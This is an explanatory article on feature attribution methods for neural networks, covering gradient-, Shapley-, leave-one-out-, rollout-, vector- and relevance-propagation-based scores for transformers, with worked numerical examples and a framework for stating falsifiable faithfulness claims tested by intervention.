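# Testing feature attribution methods by intervention rather than by agreement between rankings

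## What attribution scores are and what it means for them to be faithful

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it mattered to that output. Some methods score internal parts of a neural network, such as single neurons, in the same way. Developers use the scores to debug models, and a doctor or a judge may see them presented beside a prediction as the reason for it.

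Dozens of feature attribution methods exist, and they often disagree about the same prediction. Researchers have no list of which inputs a network trained on real data used, so they have had to look for indirect evidence that a method's scores are right. One common kind of evidence is agreement, where two methods rank the features in a similar order. A more direct kind is intervention, which means changing a feature or an internal value, running the model again and recording how the output changes. Comparing the two requires some idea of what the scores are and what it would mean for them to be right.

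### Models, scores and baselines

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) represents a model as a function $f$ from an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to a single real number. Most networks produce many numbers, so the analyst picks one to explain, usually the logit of a class (the network's raw score for that class before the scores are converted to probabilities). The attribution is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$, where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, positive if the feature raised the chosen output and negative if it lowered it.

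Saying that a feature pushed the output up or down requires a reference point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, mostly without noticing, with what would have happened without the cause. A network needs a number in every input slot, so a feature's absence has to be represented by a particular number. The baseline $x'$ is the reference input that supplies it. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and an all-zero vector for text; others use the average input or random draws from the training data. None of these choices is neutral. For example, some methods multiply by the difference $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline a black pixel scores exactly zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

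### Four ways to compute a score

Gradient times input takes the slope of the output with respect to a feature, at the input itself, and multiplies it by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

It is the cheapest of the four, since one backward pass through the network yields every slope at once.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

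$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(z(t)\bigr)\, dt, \qquad z(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

The point $z(t)$ lies a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input, and $\partial_i f$ is the slope of $f$ with respect to feature $i$. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on them. Start with every feature absent, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and note how far the output moves when feature $i$ has its turn. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all orders:

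$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. An exact computation for $d$ features needs $2^d$ values of $v$. According to Sarpong and Commey, this is infeasible beyond about 20 features, so most software approximates the result by sampling.

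Leave-one-out swaps a single feature for its baseline value, reruns the model and subtracts:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = x'_i]})$$

Computing leave-one-out values exactly takes one run per feature, which means many runs when the features are the words of a long document. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents a randomized algorithm that estimates the values for a whole text together and computes only a few of them exactly.

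The four methods give the same scores on a linear model. For example, let $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 1$, with input $(3, 4, 2)$ and a baseline of zero for every feature. The output is 4 at the input and 1 at the baseline, so the scores should account for a difference of 3. The slopes are 2, −1 and 0.5 everywhere, so gradient times input gives 6, −4 and 1. Integrated gradients gives the same scores because the slopes it averages are constant. For leave-one-out, zeroing $x_1$ lowers the output from 4 to −2, zeroing $x_2$ raises it to 8, and zeroing $x_3$ lowers it to 3, so the scores are again 6, −4 and 1. These are also the Shapley values, because no term of the model contains two features and each feature therefore contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added.

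Even here, the match depends on the zero baseline. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. If the three averages are 3, 1 and 0, SHAP gives 0, −3 and 1. The first feature has the largest gradient times input score, 6, but its SHAP value is 0 because the feature is at its average.

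The slope alone is yet another quantity. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model of capital after ten years, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with 100,000 in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The second investment's slope is almost ten times the first's, but the first contributes 105,000 to the total and the second only 10,000 (which the paper misprints as 1,000). Slopes are the right basis for deciding where to invest the next unit of money, but they poorly explain where the present total came from.

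The four methods give different scores once features interact. The table shows their scores on the linear model and on three small functions, all with a zero baseline. The last function uses ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

| Function and input | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model above, (3, 4, 2) | 6, −4, 1 | 6, −4, 1 | 6, −4, 1 | 6, −4, 1 |
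| $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product equals 1, but the leave-one-out scores sum to 2 because removing either factor reduces the product to 0. For the minimum, Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that a preference between integrated gradients and Shapley values seems "somewhat subjective". In the last row, the function flattens out at 1, so its slope at the input is zero even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Interaction doesn't cause this problem, since the function has only one feature.

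All of these scores are computed correctly. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out can match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature can't represent how two features interact. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. When Sarpong and Commey move it from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in the product example, the integrated-gradients scores change from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1.

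### Faithfulness and plausibility

If several incompatible sets of scores can all be correct by their own definitions, they have to be judged by some other standard. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards that researchers had been conflating. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge then acts on a reason that had no part in the forecast.

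Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. In their example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

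Models can reach answers in ways that look wrong to people. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT on multiple-choice reading comprehension, where it reached 65.7% accuracy. They then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1. In such cases, a faithful attribution would often give the question very little weight, and a human reader would mark that attribution as a mistake.

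Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model, so the two will differ somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that a search for strictly faithful methods will always fail. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance and the model's training covered the altered inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also treats faithfulness as graded and calls for checking an explanation's predictions against the model's behaviour under intervention. Under such definitions, a claim that a method is faithful has to specify the interventions, because a method might predict the effects of deleting words well and the effects of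 replacing them badly.

### Observing and intervening

An analyst can observe a model by recording quantities from an unaltered run, such as gradients or neuron activations, or intervene by changing a value and running the model again. The resulting change in the output is the intervention effect, and the new value is the replacement value. Leave-one-out uses an intervention effect directly as a score, with the baseline as the replacement value. Analysts can also intervene on values inside the model. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) describes erasing words, single dimensions of word vectors and hidden units, and measuring how much this harms or benefits the model's decision.

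When features are correlated, Shapley values based on observing a feature can differ from those based on setting it. Suppose a model computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, ignoring $x_2$, and that in the data the two features always have the same value, +1 or −1, equally often. If we only observe that $x_2 = 1$, the expected output is 1, because $x_1$ must also be 1. If we instead set $x_2$ to 1 and let $x_1$ vary as it does in the data, the expected output is 0. At the input (1, 1), Shapley values based on observation give each feature ½, even though the model ignores $x_2$. Those based on intervention give $x_1$ a value of 1 and $x_2$ a value of 0, which reflects how the model uses them.

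Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the observed expectation, but to make it computable they offer an approximation that assumes independent features, which amounts to the intervention. Researchers still dispute which to use, as Sarpong and Commey recount. The intervention runs the model on inputs that never occur in the data, such as (−1, 1), and some researchers consider the model's behaviour on those inputs irrelevant. The intervention is better suited to the narrower question of what the network computes, provided that the strange inputs do not themselves cause the effect. Neither approach produces scores that show what would happen in the world. For example, changing the income field on a loan application shows how the model treats income, but not what a raise would do for the applicant.

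### Comparing two rankings

Researchers who compare attribution methods often discard the sizes of the scores and keep their order. Two statistics measure how similar two orders are, both running from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's rho uses the gap $\delta_i$ between an item's two ranks. For $n$ items without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

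Kendall's tau goes through all pairs of items and counts the $C$ pairs that both lists put in the same order and the $D$ pairs that they put in opposite orders:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose two methods score the words of "not a good film". Method A gives "good" 0.50, "not" 0.30, "film" 0.15 and "a" 0.05. Method B gives "not" 0.90, "good" 0.06, "film" 0.03 and "a" 0.01. The ranks of "good" and "not" each differ by one and the other two match, so the rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 2)/(4 \times 15) = 0.8$. The methods rank different words first, yet most readers would take 0.8 for strong agreement. Neither set of scores necessarily reflects the effect of deleting each word.

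### How a transformer passes information

Many disputed attribution scores concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains, a transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position.

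Each layer has two blocks. In the first, several attention heads move information between positions. For position $i$, a head computes an attention weight $a_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$; the weights are positive and sum to 1. The head also multiplies the vector at each position $j$ by a learned matrix $W_V$, which gives that position's value vector. It adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights, passes the sum through a second matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to what was already at position $i$:

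$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \sum_{\text{heads } h} \; \sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W^{h}_V W^{h}_O$$

The first $x_i$ on the right is the residual connection, which carries the old vector forward unchanged so that the new terms are added to it. The second block, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately and adds its output in the same way. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector at the final position into a logit for every possible next token.

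All four scoring methods apply to language models with small changes. A token's vector has many entries, so gradient times input multiplies each entry by its slope and sums the products into one score per token. Leave-one-out removes a token and compares the probability of the predicted word before and after.

The additions give information many routes to the output. Ferrando and colleagues describe a simplified transformer with two attention layers of one head each and no feed-forward blocks. An input vector can reach the output by four paths, which pass through neither head, only the first, only the second, or both. Each additional such layer doubles the number of paths, so twenty layers produce over a million. Several attribution methods reduce all these paths to one score per token using only the attention weights. But a weight $a_{ij}$ determines only the share of a value vector that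 a head passes on, not the vector's length or how later layers use it.

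## How attribution scores are derived from propagation inside a network

An attention weight connects two positions in one layer. In the first layer, each position holds only its own token, so the weight also connects two tokens. A few layers later, every position holds a mixture of tokens, and a large weight on the third position no longer shows how much of the third token gets through. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) reports this problem in a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. Above the third layer, the model's attention weights were almost uniform and gave little indication of which word it relied on.

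Several methods track a quantity through all the layers to produce one score per input token. Rollout and attention flow track attention weights, GlobEnc and ALTI track vectors, and layer-wise relevance propagation tracks portions of the output. Each method relies on the propagation claim that the tracked quantity shows how much each input contributes to the output. Most of these methods date from 2022 or earlier, but Sarpong and Commey still list rollout and relevance propagation as the standard attribution methods for transformers.

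### Multiplying attention weights

Abnar and Zuidema built rollout on the residual connection. If one leaves out the value and output matrices, the update for all positions together is $V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I)V_l$. Row $i$ of $V_l$ is the vector at position $i$, $W$ holds the layer's attention weights averaged over its heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes every row add up to 1 again:

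$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Rollout treats $A_{ij}$ as the proportion of position $i$'s new vector that came from position $j$. To follow a token through several layers, it multiplies the proportions along each path and adds the products. This is matrix multiplication, so the scores are the rows of $A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$. A classifier usually reads the final vector of an extra token, so the relevant row is that token's.

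Take two tokens and two identical layers, in an encoder such as BERT, where a position can also attend to later ones:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.46 & 0.54 \\ 0.3375 & 0.6625 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row gives the scores for position 1. Token 1's score is the sum of two paths. The path that stays at position 1 throughout contributes $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, and the path through position 2 contributes $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.10$, for a total of 0.46. Token 2's score is $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.54$.

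The arithmetic is exact, and it would describe the network exactly if each layer only averaged every vector with the attention-weighted mean of all the vectors. The final vector at position 1 would then be $0.46x_1 + 0.54x_2$. Assuming that token identities mix linearly in proportion to attention means treating the network this way. Real layers also apply the value and output matrices, normalise the vectors and run a feed-forward block. Even in the simplified network, 0.54 is the share of $x_2$ in the final vector, not in the output, because the classifier may give $x_2$ no weight.

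The formula's equal weighting of attention and the residual connection is another assumption. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues in which the residual connection far outweighed the mixing between tokens. If only a fifth of each new vector came from attention, the formula would be $A = 0.2W + 0.8I$. The first row of the product would then be roughly (0.72, 0.28), and the two tokens would swap ranks even though no attention weight had changed.

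Attention flow, from the same paper as rollout, uses the same matrix $A$ but treats its entries as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the largest total flow possible between it and the chosen position without exceeding any capacity. A single path carries as much as its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, token 1 gets $\min(0.6, 0.6) + \min(0.4, 0.25) = 0.85$ and token 2 gets $\min(0.6, 0.4) + \min(0.4, 0.75) = 0.80$, which reverses rollout's order. The scores don't add up to 1 because the algorithm computes each token's maximum separately.

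The maximum flow is as exact as rollout's product, but treating either as a measure of importance is equally an inference. If anything, rollout is closer to the forward pass, which uses attention weights as multipliers, whereas flow treats them as capacities. Yet Abnar and Zuidema judged flow more reliable, based on rank correlations. They reasoned that both methods simplify so much that rollout's strictness doesn't make it more accurate.

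Neither method uses the model's output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to a vision transformer, notes that the scores are the same regardless of which class logit is highest. The scores also can't be negative, so they don't distinguish a word that counted against the model's answer from one that counted for it.

Depth is also a problem, because every $A$ has non-negative rows that add up to 1, and multiplying such matrices tends to make the rows alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. It is 0.35 for the matrix $A$ above and $0.35^2 = 0.1225$ for $A^2$. After six such layers, the entries of the two rows would differ by less than 0.002 and both rows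 would be close to (0.38, 0.62), so every position would have nearly the same pair of scores.

Biccari and colleagues observed this in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, where the rows of the rollout became more alike with depth. They point out that similar rows alone are not evidence that a model has learned anything, and they use rollout only to diagnose attention, explicitly not as a faithful attribution. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) warns that rollout may yield diffuse maps in deep language models. Abnar and Zuidema had already noted a further bias in such models. Early tokens are visible to more positions than late ones, so they receive more of the score unless the analyst corrects for it.

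Later methods kept the multiplication but changed its inputs. GAE (generic attention explainability), which Chefer and colleagues introduced in 2021, ties the scores to a chosen output by weighting the attention maps with their gradients before rollout. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes this design as "weight-then-rollout" and counts it among the most influential for transformers.

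### Following vectors instead of weights

A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little to a head's output if its value vector is short. Suppose the value vectors in the example have a single entry each, 5 for token 1 and 1 for token 2. With attention weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the head outputs $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8$. Token 1 supplies 1.0 of that and token 2 supplies 0.8, although token 2 has four times the attention weight.

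Kobayashi and colleagues extended this bookkeeping to a whole attention block, including the residual connection and the layer normalisation that follows. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result. The block's output at position $i$ is then a sum with one vector for each token representation that enters the layer:

$$y_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \text{constant terms}$$

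The vector $T_i(x_j)$ contains everything the heads moved from position $j$ to position $i$, divided by the standard deviation. For $j = i$ it also contains the old vector at that position. This decomposition is exact for a single run, given that run's attention weights and standard deviation.

The inference begins when each vector has to become a number. GlobEnc uses the vector's ordinary (Euclidean) length. ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) presented in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, uses its distance from the result:

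$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\bigr)}{\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\bigr)}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The closer $T_i(x_j)$ lies to the output $y_i$, the larger the token's contribution, and a token whose vector is farther from $y_i$ than zero is has a contribution of zero. Ferrando and colleagues replaced the length because it ignores a vector's direction and because it squares every entry, which lets a few unusually large dimensions dominate it.

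Scoring tokens by vector length can give different results from ALTI. Suppose one token contributes the vector (5, 0) and another contributes (−2, 0), so the output is (3, 0). The vectors have lengths 5 and 2, which give shares of 0.71 and 0.29, while ALTI gives 1 and 0. Neither method shows that the second token reduced the output from 5 to 3, because length ignores the sign and ALTI sets the negative contribution to zero.

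GlobEnc also covers more of the layer than ALTI, since it includes the second residual connection and the second normalisation. But the feed-forward block between them is non-linear and cannot be split exactly into one vector per token, so Modarressi and colleagues leave out its direct contribution. The block affects the scores only through the standard deviation in the second normalisation.

To trace attribution back to the input, GlobEnc and ALTI both multiply their matrices across layers, as rollout does. They therefore share rollout's main assumption, that whatever a later layer takes from a position's vector contains each token's contribution in the same proportions as the whole vector. But a layer can use only part of a vector. For example, a position might hold the vector (1, 1), with the first entry from token 1 and the second from token 2. GlobEnc's length and ALTI's distance both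 credit each token with half. If the next layer's value matrix uses only the second entry, nothing from token 1 gets any further, but the matrix product still passes on token 1's half of the credit.

ALTI-Logit, a 2023 successor to ALTI, splits the logit of the predicted word into the contributions of all attention and feed-forward blocks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and extends it to the Llama family of models. ALTI-Logit distributes the attention part over the input tokens with ALTI's matrices, but it doesn't distribute the feed-forward part. Biases aside, the token scores add up to the logit only when the feed-forward contributions are included. A word that matters because a feed-forward block acted on it can therefore score low.

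### Passing the output backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts at the other end. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers, well before transformers existed. The chosen output, for instance a logit of 4, is the total relevance. Every neuron passes the relevance that it receives back to its inputs, and the total has to stay the same from layer to layer:

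$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{layer } l} R_i \;=\; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{layer } l+1} R_j \;=\; f(x)$$

This is the conservation rule. It leaves open how a neuron divides its relevance, and the usual answer is in proportion to what each input contributed to the neuron's sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + b_j}\, R_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is the neuron's bias. Software adds a tiny number to the denominator so that it can't be zero. On the linear model from the previous section, $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 1$ at (3, 4, 2), the output of 4 splits into 6, −4 and 1 for the inputs and 1 for the bias. The input scores match those from all four methods in the earlier table. They sum to 3 because the remaining 1 is assigned to the bias. Arras and colleagues note that in practice the token scores add up to the logit only if every bias is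 zero.

Conservation is a weak constraint. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a family of rules that handle positive and negative contributions separately. One of these rules gives relevance only to positive contributions. On the same linear model, it assigns 3, 0 and 0.5 to the inputs and 0.5 to the bias. The total is still 4, but $x_2$ now scores 0 instead of −4, even though it lowers the output. Dividing the 4 equally among the inputs would also conserve it. A correct total therefore shows that the software lost no relevance during propagation, but not that the relevance went to the right inputs.

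Transformers contain two operations that the proportional rule doesn't cover, layer normalisation and the product of attention weights with value vectors. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed what goes wrong if one simply applies gradient times input there. For layer normalisation, their result simplifies to

$$R_{\text{in}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}\; R_{\text{out}}$$

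where $R_{\text{out}}$ is the total relevance that arrives at the output of the normalisation, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the total that reaches its input $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, about one part in 100,000 survives. The reason is that doubling every entry of a vector barely changes its normalised version. The slope along that direction is almost zero, and gradient times input measures exactly that slope. In attention heads the total also changes, by an amount that depends on how the raw attention scores vary together with the token vectors.

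Ali and colleagues addressed this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. This makes attention and normalisation linear, so the proportional rule applies. In code, it takes a few commands that stop gradients from flowing through those values, followed by ordinary gradient times input. The result is exact for a frozen copy of the network whose attention pattern and normalisation can't respond to the input. Applying it to the real network assumes that the contributions are the same in both. A word that affects the answer mainly by redirecting attention gets no relevance for that effect.

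Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, closed that gap by sending relevance through the attention weights too. Where the network multiplies two numbers, each gets half of the product's relevance. In the earlier example with an output of 1.8, freezing the attention weights gives the two tokens 1.0 and 0.8. AttnLRP splits each token's share equally between its value and its attention weight, so the first token gets 0.5 for each and the second gets 0.4 for each.

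The relevance of 0.9 on the attention weights then passes back through the softmax, which turns raw scores into weights that sum to 1. Raw scores of 0 and 1.39 produce weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and AttnLRP's rule assigns those raw scores relevances of 0 and −0.44, so the total falls from 0.9 to −0.44. Arras and colleagues defend this loss by comparing it to a bias, since a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. But the split between tokens is also arbitrary. Raw scores of −1.39 and 0 produce the same weights, but the rule then assigns the −0.44 to token 1 instead of token 2.

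The equal split has a similar weakness. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. The inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$. Setting any one input to zero reduces the output to zero in both cases, so neither set of shares measures the effect of removing an input. In the paper's tests on BERT, the older frozen-attention variant agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, even though AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete many features in order of score.

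### Extensions since 2025

Much of the recent work on relevance propagation corrects how relevance is tracked and divided. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) accounts for the relevance that belongs to the position information a transformer receives along with its tokens. Conservation fails if the software ignores this relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines the rules for a network's elementary operations instead of its layers, so that they don't depend on a particular architecture. Its rule for addition divides relevance by absolute size. If 6 and −4 add up to 2, and the relevance to be divided is also 2, they receive 1.2 and 0.8, whereas the proportional rule would give them 6 and −4.

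In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that a heat map can look right even when relevance is not conserved. They studied vision transformers that merge neighbouring image patches at successive stages, which AttnLRP has no rule for. When the software fell back on plain gradients, relevance dropped to exactly zero deep in some networks and grew several times over in others. The heat maps still highlighted the right object, because a map can sum to zero and still have a highest point. Their method reduces attention and merging to four kinds of operation, each with a rule that conserves relevance. These rules restore the total, but many other rules would too.

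*RelP* (2025) uses relevance propagation to estimate the effects of activation patching. Researchers often use activation patching to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. They replace an internal value with the value it takes on another input and measure the change in the output. Doing this for every component is slow, so they estimate the changes from gradients, which can be inaccurate in large models. RelP uses relevance rules in place of the gradients. This makes propagated scores more testable, because each one estimates the effect of a particular intervention, and anyone can run that intervention to measure the error.

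The most complete successor to rollout is TensorLens. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, write an entire transformer as one linear operation whose coefficients depend on the input. They fix the attention weights and the standard deviations at their actual values, as Ali and colleagues did. For the feed-forward blocks, they write each non-linear activation $\phi(z)$ as the ratio $\phi(z)/z$ times $z$ and fix the ratio as well. Multiplying all the layers gives a block of coefficients $T_{ij}$ for every pair of positions, and

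$$F(X)_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $F(X)_i$ is the network's output vector at position $i$. Apart from biases, which need extra terms, the equation holds exactly for the input that produced the coefficients. Unlike rollout, it keeps track of which entries of a vector came from which token, so the paint-mixing assumption is gone. The price is size. For 128 tokens with 768 entries each, the full object has nearly ten billion coefficients, and the experiments stop at models with a billion parameters.

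An analyst still has to reduce each block to a number, for example by taking its norm or projecting it onto a class logit. With the projection, the scores add up to that logit, again apart from biases. Atad and colleagues also concede that they chose the ratio $\phi(z)/z$ for simplicity. Other ways of writing the activation would give the same output but distribute it differently over the tokens.

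They tested both the norm and a projection onto the network's input and output vectors by masking up to 30% of the input in order of score and measuring how far the final vector moved. On the image model DeiT-Base, the area under the resulting curve was above 0.82 for the projection and below 0.6 for each of eight older combinations, including versions of rollout and GlobEnc. The ordering was the same on BERT. The results were less clear on language models that generate text, including Pythia-1B.

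Atad and colleagues also prove a bound on the error when the input changes. If $T_X$ is the operation computed at $X$ and $\varepsilon$ is the change, then

$$\|T_X(X + \varepsilon) - F(X + \varepsilon)\| \;\le\; \|T_X\|\,\|\varepsilon\| + \|F(X + \varepsilon) - F(X)\|$$

The last term is the size of the intervention's effect. The bound therefore permits more error when a change has a larger effect, and a method that always predicted no change in the output would also satisfy it.

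## Stating a propagation claim so that it can fail

Like the TensorLens bound, many claims stated in words are too easy to satisfy. For example, it is hard to name an experiment that would disprove the claim "Rollout shows which tokens matter". A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be false, a requirement the philosopher Karl Popper placed at the centre of science. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) lists falsifiable claims among its criteria for papers on explainability. It also cites a 2023 review in which one in three papers evaluated their methods only with anecdotes.

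### Four versions of one hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers who study neural networks rely too much on intuition and appealing pictures. To show how to do better, they give four versions, from very weak to strong, of one hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of input, such as curves in an image.

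The very weak version is that selective neurons are the foundation of how a network functions. No experiment can test this, because nobody can say what a network without this foundation would look like. The weak version is that if selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons. This version can be tested, but finding a few such neurons would be weak evidence that selectivity is important, because some might turn up by chance and others might exist in a network that doesn't need them.

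The average version predicts that if selectivity is necessary for the highest test accuracy, ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy. It replaces the vague word "important" with a causal role and specifies an experiment and an outcome. The strong version adds how large the loss should be and on which images it should occur. Ablating a neuron selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. The strong version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves through a combination of many neurons. If so, removing the combination should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

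Leavitt and Morcos say that the strong version also separates necessity from sufficiency. That seems to overstate what it can show, because both experiments remove activity, and Leavitt and Morcos note elsewhere in the paper that removing single neurons can't establish that selectivity is sufficient.

The claim about rollout can go through the same four steps:

| Version | Claim about rollout | What would refute it |
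|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Rollout shows which tokens matter. | Nothing, because "matter" has no stated meaning |
| Weak | If rollout tracks what matters, some important tokens should have high scores. | A complete absence of such tokens, which is unlikely even with random scores |
| Average | Replacing the token with the highest score changes the output. | A top-scoring token whose replacement changes nothing |
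| Strong | The higher a token's score, the more its replacement changes the output. If the value vectors decide what gets through, scores that include them should predict the changes better. | Effects in a different order, or better predictions from the rival scores |

Much of the informal evidence for heat maps supports only the weak version. Abnar and Zuidema discuss a sentence that begins "the article on", for which their model correctly predicts a singular verb. Rollout gives high scores to the subject, "article", and also to the plural noun "systems", which could have misled the model. In a second sentence, the model is wrong and rollout gives a high score to a noun that is not the subject, which they suggest can explain the mistake. On this reading, a high score on the subject is consistent with a right answer and a high score on another noun is consistent with a wrong one, so high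 scores on both are consistent with either answer.

Abnar and Zuidema also changed the number of one high-scoring noun in each sentence, for example from "article" to "articles", and the model's answer flipped. The results of these interventions fit the scores, but the paper doesn't describe making the same change to "systems", the noun whose high score is in doubt.

### What a testable claim has to specify

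In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) set three requirements for a falsifiable claim about a model's internals: a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. They find that many current claims fall short, partly because the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Rollout scores tokens, which are stable units, so the strong version of the claim meets the first requirement, but the analyst has to supply further details to meet the other two. The table gives one possible set of these details for Abnar and Zuidema's task.

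| Part of the claim | Possible choice for rollout |
|---|---|
| Change | One input token at a time |
| Replacement value | The model's token for unknown words |
| Held constant | All other tokens; the attention weights may respond |
| Output | Singular logit minus plural logit |
| Prediction | Order of the effects within a sentence, ignoring their sign |
| Inputs | Test sentences that the model did not see in training |
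| Tolerance | An average Kendall's tau of at least 0.5, so about three pairs in four in the right order |
| Null | Rollout scores from 20 copies of the model with random weights |
| Refuting result | An average tau below 0.5, or a random copy that does at least as well |

Other choices are just as legitimate but test different claims. If the analyst lets the attention weights change in response to the replacement, the measured effect includes any redirection of attention. Freezing the attention weights limits the measured effect to what passes through the value vectors.

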